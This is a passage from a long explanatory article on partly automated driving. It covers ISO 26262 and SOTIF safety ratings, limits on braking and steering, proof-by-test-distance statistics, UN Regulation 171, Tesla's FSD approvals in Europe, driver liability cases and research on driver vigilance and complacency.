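| Brake at 9 m/s² for at most 1 s | 4.2 s | Gap shrinks to 20 m | S2, E4, C2: ASIL B |
| Brake at 9 m/s² for at most 0.5 s | 7.7 s | Gap shrinks to 27 m | S1, E4, C1: QM |
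| Brake at 3.5 m/s² until the driver overrides | 4.4 s | Gap shrinks to 27 m | S3, E4, C1: ASIL B |

Limiting how long the system can brake also limits how much speed the car loses. One second of full braking removes 32 km/h, so a car following at the same speed cannot hit the braking car at a closing speed of more than 32 km/h, even if the following driver never reacts. With half a second of braking, the limit is 16 km/h.

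The driver's ability to override the system lowers the reliability it needs by making faults more controllable. ISO gives the example of adaptive cruise control whose braking the driver cancels by pressing the accelerator. If the system brakes at 3.5 m/s², a driver who does this after 1.5 seconds has already lost 19 km/h. Override is therefore much more useful when the braking is gentle.

Limited steering torque helps in a similar way. If the steering motor is too weak to turn the wheel against a driver's grip, the driver can hold the car in its lane.

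A software limit does not automatically qualify a system for the lower rating. ISO requires engineers to rate a system as if it had no safety mechanisms of its own. They may consider the physical limits of the brakes or steering motor, but not a monitoring program meant to restrict them. If only software imposes the limit, the hazard stays at ASIL D, and the program that enforces the limit has to meet that level.

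This still saves a lot of work, because a program that cuts off braking after half a second needs only a clock and a brake signal, and engineers can check it exhaustively. The software that decides whether a shape on the road is a lorry is far more complicated. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains that a monitor that enforces the bounds can let the main system meet a lower ASIL. Limiting the main system's authority therefore moves the strictest requirements to the monitor, which is simple enough to meet them.

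### Limits in the standards

Industry standards and UN rules set the limits for common functions:

| Function | Rule | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | ISO 15622 | Average braking of up to 3.5 m/s² above 72 km/h, rising to 5 m/s² below 18 km/h |
| Lane keeping assistance | ISO 11270 | Sideways acceleration of up to 3 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² per second |
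| Continuous lane-keeping steering | UN Regulation 79 | The same two limits for cars; the driver must be able to override with no more than 50 newtons at the wheel |
| Corrective steering, such as a nudge back into the lane | UN Regulation 79 | Override with no more than 50 newtons; in cars, an audible warning if a lane-based intervention lasts longer than 10 seconds |

Fifty newtons is about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, so nearly any driver can manage it.

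Even within these limits, the driver has little time to react. If lane keeping steers a car out of the middle of its lane as hard as ISO 11270 allows, on a straight road and with the same lane and car widths as before, the car reaches the edge of the lane after roughly one second. A driver with both hands on the wheel may feel the pull and resist it in that time, but one second is very short for a driver whose hands are in their lap. The 50-newton rule keeps the force needed to override the system manageable, but it cannot ensure that the driver reacts in time.

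The limits also do not prevent errors of omission, and can add to them. A car braking from 120 km/h at 3.5 m/s² needs about 160 metres to stop. The broken-down car in the motorway example is 100 metres away. Unless the driver or the emergency brake intervenes, a car using adaptive cruise control will hit it at about 73 km/h, even if the system detects it perfectly and brakes as hard as its limit allows. At 120 km/h, steering limited to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration cannot follow a flat bend with a radius below about 370 metres.

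Limiting a system's authority makes its wrong actions milder but means it leaves more undone. This is a good trade-off for an intervention system, since the driver was already responsible for whatever the system didn't do. With continuous control, however, it gives the driver more omissions to catch.

### Hazards without a fault

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that ISO 26262 covers failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to the design intent". The standard therefore does not cover an emergency brake that reacts to the shadow of a bridge because its software recognises shadows poorly, even though every sensor, chip and line of code works as designed.

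A separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF (ISO, 2022). The analysis looks for an insufficiency, such as a camera program that confuses shadows with objects, and a triggering condition, such as a low sun behind a bridge. Together they make the car behave dangerously, and somebody may get hurt if no one can control the result.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can fix a known hazardous scenario, for example by retraining the software or disabling the function in those conditions. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because developers can't write tests for scenarios they haven't thought of. They therefore drive long distances, partly to come across such scenarios by chance.

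Törngren and colleagues expect such performance limitations to remain in any system to some degree. Developers can reduce the risk by narrowing the conditions in which a system may operate, but narrowing them too far makes the system useless. Limited authority helps because it doesn't require anyone to predict the cause. A half-second limit on braking works the same way whether a shadow, a steel plate or something unforeseen triggers the brakes.

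The ASIL table has no equivalent for these hazards. The manufacturer has to set its own acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of false braking, and produce evidence that the car meets it.

### Switching off or carrying on

An emergency brake that detects a fault in its radar can switch itself off and turn on a warning light while the driver continues to drive. ISO lists "switched off" among its examples of a safe state. This makes the designer's job much easier because the system can shut down at the slightest sign of a fault, although it will then sometimes fail to activate when needed.

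Switching off lane centring in a bend is safe only if the driver takes over the steering within about a second. With conditional automation, the driver may be watching a film, so the system cannot safely switch off and has to keep driving until the driver responds. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can shut down safely, and fail-operational if it must keep working after a fault.

In *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real-World Environments*, Stelzer, Strasser and colleagues attribute this change to the loss of the driver as the "last safety instance". They built a test rig with three range sensors side by side. When the middle sensor failed, a pedestrian disappeared from the data. The other two then widened their field of view, and the pedestrian reappeared in less detail.

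Törngren and colleagues note that stopping immediately could be very risky in a tunnel or in the left lane of a motorway. A system that cannot hand control to a driver therefore needs enough working equipment after a fault to reach a safer place, which makes it much more expensive than one that can.

### What 20 successes in 20 trials prove

Engineers can check some controllability ratings by experiment. They recruit ordinary drivers, put them in a simulator or on a test track, introduce the error without warning and record whether each driver avoids harm, for example by staying in the lane.

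Much of this practice comes from three European projects called RESPONSE, which ran from 1998 to 2008. They led to RESPONSE 3's *Code of Practice*, which manufacturers follow voluntarily. According to its successor for automated driving, L3Pilot's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), technical limits and liability worries had been delaying driver assistance. The RESPONSE 3 code gave manufacturers common targets for how drivers and assistance systems should interact, and it aims at systems that the driver can fully control.

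ISO 26262 adopts a rule of thumb from that code. If 20 drivers face the error and all 20 cope, the result counts as adequate evidence for C2.

If only 85% of all drivers could cope, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the true figure is higher than 85%, but C2 begins at 90%. If exactly 90% of drivers could cope, 20 in a row would still succeed 12% of the time, so the test does not quite establish the class for which ISO accepts it. Establishing C2 with 95% confidence would take 29 successes out of 29.

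A C1 rating requires that more than 99% of drivers can avoid harm, and proving that would take 299 successes in 299 trials. ISO accepts that such a test may not be feasible and allows expert judgement instead, so C1, the most favourable rating for an error that can do harm, may rest on the weakest evidence.

The test is also strict because a design that 95% of drivers can control, comfortably within C2, has only a 36% chance of a perfect score in 20 trials.

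### How far a car must drive to prove a failure rate

The same reasoning applies to distance. Suppose failures happen at random, on average once every N kilometres. The chance of driving D kilometres without one is e^(−D/N). For 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than one per N kilometres, that chance has to be no more than 5%:

e^(−D/N) = 0.05, so D = N × ln 20 ≈ 3N

A manufacturer thus needs to drive about three times the target distance N without a failure. One failure raises the required distance to about 4.7N, and two raise it to 6.3N. The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 3N without a failure. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%.

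This is why a target of one false activation per million kilometres takes three million kilometres to prove. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h could cover that in 600 hours each. Carmakers can test on this scale, as Mercedes-Benz drove 36 million test kilometres before releasing an earlier generation of its E-Class. Deciding which activations were false is harder, as it was with the Cadillacs in the Michigan study.

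A motorway pilot that drives without supervision has nobody to correct its errors, so the natural comparison is between its rate of serious crashes and that of human drivers. Figures from Germany's Federal Statistical Office for 2012 imply one fatal accident per 662 million km on motorways. Showing with 95% confidence that the pilot does better would require it to drive about two billion km without a fatal accident.

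Even a pilot twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail that test, because it would still have a fatal accident every 1.3 billion km on average. To give it a roughly even chance of proving its superiority, the test would have to allow for about five fatal accidents and cover 6.6 billion km, about ten times the average distance between fatal accidents for human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 100 km/h would need 75 years to cover that distance, and a substantial change to the software could require the manufacturer to start again.

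Nidhi Kalra of RAND, an American research organisation, studied this problem and reached the same conclusion. She told Automotive Fleet that developers "cannot drive their way to safety", and the publication lists simulation and scenario testing as possible alternatives.

The motorway pilot needs about 2,000 times as much test driving as the emergency brake. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the motorway pilot's target concerns fatal accidents and the emergency brake's concerns braking errors, most of which hurt nobody. The emergency brake's developers can use this easier target because a limited error usually leaves people time to correct it.

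### If the driver is not paying attention

The lower reliability requirement depends on the driver. For controllability ratings, ISO assumes a driver who is fit to drive, holds a licence and obeys the law, including the duty to take care. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the classes "presuppose an attentive driver". For driverless vehicles, it proposes replacing the driver's reaction with the system's own fallback capability and how predictable the vehicle is to other road users.

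The assumption is reasonable for emergency braking, because the driver is steering and using the pedals when the error occurs, just as the test participants were. With partial automation, the driver may have had nothing to do for an hour, and the assistance itself may have made them less attentive. Whether it does is an empirical question (see "Can people supervise a system that rarely fails?"), and the reliability the system needs depends heavily on the answer.

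Suppose a lane-centring system loses the lane once per 10,000 km and drivers correct 99.9% of these errors. One error per ten million km then goes uncorrected. Engineers improve the system so that it loses the lane only once per 100,000 km, but drivers relax and now correct only 99% of the errors. The rate of uncorrected errors is still one per ten million km, so the improvement has not increased safety.

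The examples in ISO 26262 rate a highly automated function whose driver is out of the loop as C3, which assumes the driver cannot be relied on to prevent harm. Partial automation is harder to classify. An engineer who assumes that the driver supervises as the law requires could perhaps justify C1. But the standard also calls for engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as following too closely, and a lapse in the driver's attention is at least as foreseeable, so the rating could be C3. For a steering error on a motorway, rated S3 and E4, choosing C3 instead of C1 raises the classification from ASIL B to ASIL D.

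The second view is safer unless a manufacturer has evidence about its own drivers. ISO requires validation of any assumption about what the driver will do. A test in which 20 alert people respond to an error a few minutes after setting off is weak validation for a system that people use on long, uneventful journeys. A more convincing test would introduce the error late in such a journey, after weeks of use in which the system had made no mistakes.

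## What does the driver remain obliged to do?

ISO 26262 assumes a driver who obeys the law, so its controllability ratings depend on what the law demands. No single statute sets this out in full, but with partial automation the driver's duties come to this:

- Watch the road, as in a car without assistance. Drivers may rest their feet and, in some cars, their hands, but not their eyes.
- Judge whether the system suits the conditions. Snow may hide the lane markings or roadworks may have moved them, and the system may not detect either.
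- Notice the system's errors, including silent failures. A camera that reads a speed sign meant for a different road gives no alarm.
- Override the system in time, by braking, steering or switching it off.
- Answer for the outcome, which can mean a fine, a prosecution or a claim for damages.

With conditional automation, the driver does not have to watch the road or look for errors while the system drives, but must still use the system only where the rules allow.

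### The Vienna Convention and control

Much of the driver's obligation comes from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 UN treaty that most European countries have joined. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Under Article 13, the driver must keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so as to take proper care and carry out any necessary manoeuvre. A later addition to Article 8 requires drivers to keep any activity other than driving to a minimum.

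The drafters of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic were thinking of cars and draught animals, and lawyers later disagreed about whether a driver "controls" a car that steers itself. An amendment in force since March 2016 mostly settled this. Under it, a system is compatible with Articles 8 and 13 if it meets the UN's vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

In law, then, the power to intervene counts as control. The amendment does not ask whether the driver will know when to intervene.

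Under Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, a vehicle can satisfy the requirement for a driver by using an automated driving system that complies with a country's law, but only within that country. This exemption does not apply to partial automation.

### What national laws add

Germany applies its ordinary traffic rules to partial automation, including the rule that drivers must keep to a speed at which they can control the car. In 2017 it amended its Road Traffic Act for systems that drive without supervision. Anyone who switches on such a system is still legally the driver. They may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay, either when the system signals them to or when circumstances make it obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended.

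Germany also separates compensation from blame. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to victims whether or not anyone was at fault. The driver is liable too, unless they prove they were not at fault.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The driver of a car that needs such monitoring keeps every duty, however good the system is. If the government has authorised a car's self-driving feature, the "user-in-charge" is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but must still respond to a request to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

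In the United States, the states write the rules for drivers. Florida treats an engaged automated driving system as the car's operator only if the system can perform the entire driving task. Partial automation cannot, so the human is still the operator.

Neither the United States nor China is a party to the Vienna Convention, but China reaches the same result. Its official term for partial automation is "combined driver assistance", and its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for these systems in September 2025. In a guiding case published in February 2026, the Supreme People's Court held that someone who switches on such a system is still the person driving. The defendant had been drinking and had moved to the passenger seat.

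### How Regulation 171 divides the task

National traffic laws govern what drivers must do. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, sets requirements for manufacturers of partly automated driving systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems.

Under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), only the driver is in charge of and responsible for "dynamic control", which means much the same as SAE International's "dynamic driving task". SAE says a Level 2 system performs part of that task, whereas under the regulation the system only assists the driver.

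The technical requirements leave the driver to deal with much that the system may fail to do. A system must always do what the regulation says it "shall" do, but UNECE accepts that it may not always be able to do what it "shall aim to" do. A system that detects a risk of collision "shall aim to" avoid the crash or make it less severe, so one that sometimes fails to do either can still be legal.

The system also doesn't have to recognise every condition it cannot handle. The manufacturer must document any limit the system cannot detect, and justify to the approval authority why this is safe. The driver's duty to judge conditions matters most at those limits, because the car will give no warning there.

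The driver must also help ensure that the car follows traffic rules. When the driver commands a lane change, the system helps to carry it out without ensuring that it is legal. When the system starts a manoeuvre itself, the manufacturer must have designed it to follow national traffic rules. But UNECE recognises that these rules vary too much between countries for the system to comply fully, and expects the driver to help where it falls short.

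In return, the manufacturer must keep the system's actions controllable, including those caused by failures, and allow for the driver's reaction time. The driver must be able to override or switch off the system at any time. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. UNECE concedes that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read or understand the instructions.

### Hands off, and manoeuvres nobody asked for

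The original regulation required a hands-on warning within seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, and left the paragraphs meant for hands-off driving blank. It named three kinds of manoeuvre: those the driver commands, those the system proposes and the driver confirms, and those the system initiates, only notifying the driver before starting. It also left the detailed rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank.

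UN members have since filled in these blanks. According to a United Nations notice (2025), the first series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, after no country applying the regulation had objected within six months. The amendments opened the way to hands-off driving on motorways.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the second series extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways, and to periods when the car is not prompting the driver to hold the wheel. A car could then start overtaking by itself on a motorway while the driver's hands are in their lap. It could also start a manoeuvre by itself in a city, but the driver's hands would have to be on the wheel.

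UNECE wanted common minimum requirements partly because carmakers were already developing systems that the older steering rules did not allow. The requirements would be backed by audits, track and road tests, and monitoring after sale. UNECE also expects assistance to reduce the driver's workload. The second series tightens driver monitoring and requires manufacturers to report serious crashes.

The safety evidence was thinner. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* includes minutes of a UN working party's meeting in January 2026. China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The working party's chair said he would welcome safety data from all delegations. Little data could have existed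 by then, since the first series had been binding for less than four months.

Norway also had reservations about the draft itself. Its delegate welcomed the stricter driver monitoring, but said that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving. The worry is reasonable, because a car that initiates overtaking while nobody holds the wheel seems to the driver much like one that drives itself, even though the driver must still catch its mistakes.

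The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based road safety group, put the objection more strongly in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, said the rules create a "grey zone" between assistance and automation in which the human stays fully responsible in law. ETSC shares the worry that better systems make drivers less attentive. It adds that a camera can confirm where drivers are looking but not what they are thinking about, and UNECE accepts this.

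Despite the objections, the UN committee that votes on the amendments adopted the second series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. If the new series follows the same six-month procedure as the first, it will take effect around the start of 2027.

Carmakers have already asked for the rules to allow more. A draft of April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. The carmakers' international association proposed defining these as roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no crossings at the same level, but that pedestrians and cyclists may use. Norway asked what the safety benefit would be, and China said the concept did not fit its road classification. In May the working party amended the draft and sent it to a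 vote scheduled for November 2026.

### Tesla's system in Europe

Tesla sought approval for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system without waiting for the second series. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology that does not comply with existing rules. In a letter that month, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC said that the system appeared to go beyond even the second series.

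RDW says that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers need not keep their hands on the wheel but must be ready to take it immediately. Italy's transport ministry, which approved the system in November, says instead that drivers must keep both hands on the wheel at all times, according to unwire.hk's *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批* (2026). A Dutch owner who drives to Rome may therefore have to hold the wheel there but not at home, even though the software is the same.

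In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW cites as evidence more than 1,000 test runs it carried out and data from 1.8 million km of European driving with the system. After approval, nearly 40,000 Teslas drove about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Even if that means no incidents at all, it shows with 95% confidence only that incidents happen less than once per 8 million km, and fatal accidents are far rarer than that. The record also covers the car and driver together and does not measure how often drivers had to step in.

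When RDW announced the approval, it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In its later explanation, RDW made the more modest claim that the system is "at least as safe".

Tesla has since made concessions. It renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading. It also cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Since November, drivers have also had to hold the wheel when driving faster than 130 km/h, according to *Italy preliminarily approves Tesla driver assistance system* (UA.News).

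Twelve EU countries had provisionally accepted Tesla's FSD by late November 2026. Approval across the EU needs votes from at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU population. Lautier, in *Tesla fait approuver son FSD en Italie*, puts the twelve countries' share of that population at nearly 30%, or about 47% with Germany, which promised its support in October. France refused the system in July but has since allowed trials with two cars. Even with Germany and France, Tesla would be one country and a few percentage points short.

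The committee has discussed the application several times without voting. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for a vote. Approval would affect more than Tesla, because the European Commission would have to propose changes to Regulation 171 to accommodate the technology, as ETSC points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. ETSC objects that a closed-door exemption procedure would then settle a major policy question.

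### When the driver has to answer for a crash

All these rules leave the driver responsible, but courts can still hold a manufacturer partly liable. The best-known example is *Benavides v. Tesla*.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

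McGee settled with the victims separately. At the trial in Miami, Tesla blamed him alone, arguing that he had overridden the system's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had overstated what it could do. In effect, they wanted Tesla to share the driver's duty to judge whether the system suited the road.

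In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla's total is roughly $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla has said it will appeal, so the award may still change. The verdict does not bind other juries, and two in California found for Tesla in 2023.

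Criminal law makes it harder to share blame. In December 2019 a Model S on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. Evidence indicated that he had a hand on the wheel but had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

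### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this pattern is common in automated systems. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little real control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers.

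One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions where they rarely did so. Many accounts put the crash down to pilot error. She argues that the automation helped create the situation in which the pilots made their mistakes, but received much less of the blame.

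In cars, the argument depends on what counts as control. A supervising driver can always brake, and in that sense has more control than anyone else. But braking helps only if the driver knows it is necessary, and that depends on a system somebody else designed, which may fail without warning after months of working well. The Vienna Convention covers the driver's ability to brake but not the ability to know when braking is necessary.

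There is still a good case for holding drivers responsible. They decide when to switch the system on, and nobody else can act in the last few seconds. Watching the road takes very little effort, and drivers who faced no penalty for looking away would have less reason to do it. Elish's description fits McGee badly, since he was reaching for a phone with his foot on the accelerator. It fits much better a driver who was watching the road but misjudged by half a second whether the car would brake. Yet every law described here starts by treating the two drivers alike.

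The threat of punishment can influence what drivers choose to do, such as whether they pick up a phone. But if their attention drifts without their choosing it, punishing them afterwards does little to prevent the next lapse. Whether it is fair to require drivers to stay attentive therefore depends partly on whether they are able to.

Shared fault, as in *Benavides*, resolves part of Elish's objection, but the verdict in that case came more than six years after the crash. Victims can usually show easily that a driver wasn't looking, but to show that a product was defective they need engineering evidence, much of which the manufacturer holds.

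### Rules about names

A driver who thinks the car can drive itself will misjudge most of these duties, and the name the manufacturer chooses for the product can encourage that belief. Several governments now regulate these names.

Regulation 171 prohibits manufacturers from describing a system in a way that misleads customers about its capabilities or level of automation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act lets ministers reserve certain terms for authorised self-driving vehicles, and makes it an offence to market other cars in a way likely to confuse people about whether the cars can drive themselves. In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" when advertising driver assistance.

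California has banned misleading names for partial automation since 2023. In December 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department held off suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars, and Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state.

These rules make the company partly responsible for encouraging the mistake, which is fairer than blaming only the driver. They probably help new owners most, because someone who has used a system every day for a year has learned what to expect mainly from how it drives. UNECE warns that a system may work so well that drivers confuse it with full automation, and a more modest name will not prevent that.

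## Can people supervise a system that rarely fails?

The law requires drivers supervising partial automation to watch the road at all times, and the automation is as safe as its makers intend only if drivers do so. About 28% of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had partial automation (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*), so many people now have this job. Psychologists have studied similar jobs since the 1940s, and many of their findings are discouraging.

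### How watching differs from steering

A driver who is steering knows where the car is about to go, but a supervisor has to work it out from the view through the windscreen. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that when the car steered itself, drivers still looked at points on the road that it was about to pass through, as they do when steering. But they looked further ahead and stayed on each point for less time. This may be because people are less sure of the car's path when they are not steering, and look further ahead to compensate.

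Supervisors also have to decide how much attention to pay. Wiggerich points out that experienced drivers concentrate harder out of habit when the situation calls for it. Automation can interrupt this habit, and drivers need experience with a particular system to learn when to watch it closely. Even on a daily route, the system may behave differently in rain or heavier traffic.

Researchers describe drivers as "in the loop" if they are controlling the car and following the situation, "on the loop" if they are only following it, and "out of the loop" if they have stopped following it. Partial automation requires the driver to be at least on the loop for the whole journey.

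### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case against this kind of job is a five-page paper about process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can, and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate.
2. The operator's remaining tasks are to monitor the machine and to take over when something goes wrong.
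3. Taking over requires practised skill and up-to-date knowledge of the process, and people get both by running it themselves. Skill fades without use. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
4. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.
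5. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives people a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is running the process. The best systems, which rarely need human help, may therefore require the most operator training. Airlines can provide this training in simulators, but car buyers usually get only a manual.

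Not all of this applies to cars. Most drivers still steer and brake themselves on part of every trip, so their basic skills probably fade slowly, though their knowledge of the surrounding traffic can be out of date within seconds. The fifth premise is weaker on the road, since anybody can see a lorry across the lane without following the software's calculations. However, the driver cannot see whether the software has detected the lorry.

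A partly automated car on a motorway may leave its driver about a second to respond, which makes cars a harder case in this respect than the plants Bainbridge had in mind. She thought people could take over manually if the process could be left alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

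Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. If a front tyre is slowly losing air and pulling the car to the right, a driver with both hands on the wheel would probably feel the pull. Lane centring may steer against it, so the driver learns of the problem only when the system reaches its steering limit.

### Forty minutes of watching

The fourth premise concerns the vigilance decrement: people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch. It affects even people who are trying to do the job. After two hours on a motorway, a driver may be looking straight ahead and still be slow to notice that the car has begun to follow the markings into an exit lane.

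In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) used a simulator to test how well people supervise an automated car. The car drove itself for 40 minutes while participants watched for hazards that the automation could not detect. Participants detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. The 22 young adults in the study detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the start, according to ScienceBlog's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* Participants also found the task demanding and stressful.

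A follow-up with 60 drivers varied how demanding the task was. According to Rice University (2019), accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the 40 minutes, and even in the first ten minutes drivers detected at best about 88% of the hazards. Most of the decline came between the first and second ten-minute periods, much earlier than Bainbridge's half-hour.

The evidence for the decline is strong, but the task was unusual. Participants travelled through fog past cars waiting at junctions, each visible for about a third of a second. They pressed a button if the front of a car stuck out 38 centimetres into their lane, which about one in 19 did. A hazard came every 38 or 75 seconds, depending on the experimental condition. Real automation errors are far rarer, which should make them harder to watch for, but a broken-down lorry is much easier to see than 38 centimetres of bonnet in fog. No group drove manually,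 so the experiments cannot separate the effect of automation from that of spending 40 minutes on a dull road.

Greenlee and colleagues also used the follow-up to test why people miss hazards. Drivers who passed 30 cars a minute did worse than those who passed 15. If boredom were the cause, having more to inspect should have helped, so the researchers blame overload. However, the busier groups did not decline significantly faster. The result shows that harder monitoring is less accurate, but not why monitoring gets worse with time. Boredom may still be the larger problem on an empty motorway, and its remedy, giving the driver more to do, is the opposite of the remedy for overload.

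### Complacency and lost awareness

Complacency means checking a system less because it has been working well. If a car has braked for every queue on a driver's commute for a year, the driver may start reading a message as the next queue comes into view. Unlike the vigilance decrement, complacency involves a shift of attention to something else, and the shift is not unreasonable given what the driver has seen so far.

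In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated system in a simulated cockpit while doing other tasks. Those whose automation performed at a constant level detected far fewer of its failures than those whose automation alternated between better and worse. Users of partial automation also described lapses in attention in interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. One admitted to not paying attention. Another had sometimes forgotten to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the system switched itself off.

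Situation awareness is knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver who has lost it may look up in time to see a stopped car but not know whether the next lane is free. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises evidence that drivers' gaze is more scattered during hands-off partial automation, with less attention to the centre of the road and fewer glances at the places that matter for safety.

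Drivers may not notice that they are less aware of the road when the car drives itself. According to Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, participants in a simulator rated their situation awareness higher when the car drove itself than when they drove, but they travelled further before reacting to hazards. This applied to both foreseeable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

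Another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared the same two kinds of driving and also recorded drivers' gaze. When driving manually, most drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed. With partial automation, drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre later, with less time left before a collision, but there was no consistent sign that they looked at the hazards later. Much of the delay seems to have come between looking and acting.

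### Eyes on the road and still a crash

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) examined that delay in real cars. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automation, supervised a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car at 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the XC90 would hit it. At that speed a driver has to brake at least 1.1 seconds before impact to stop in time, so the participants had nearly two seconds to react.

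The researchers ran three experiments, each time doing more to keep drivers involved:

| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | A short request to supervise a "self-driving car" | None | Six steered away, only one of them before the car braked by itself |
| 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To look at the road | Five hit the bag |
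| 60 | About half an hour of training, including a warning that the car did not detect objects on the road | To look at the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel | Sixteen hit the bag or the inflatable car |

In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at least once. The longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the conflict occurred. The reminders in the later experiments largely stopped this (see "Does driver monitoring keep drivers ready to act?"). But in those experiments the car no longer braked for the object, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it.

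Reminding drivers to hold the wheel made no measurable difference to how many crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who got reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel shortly before the collision.

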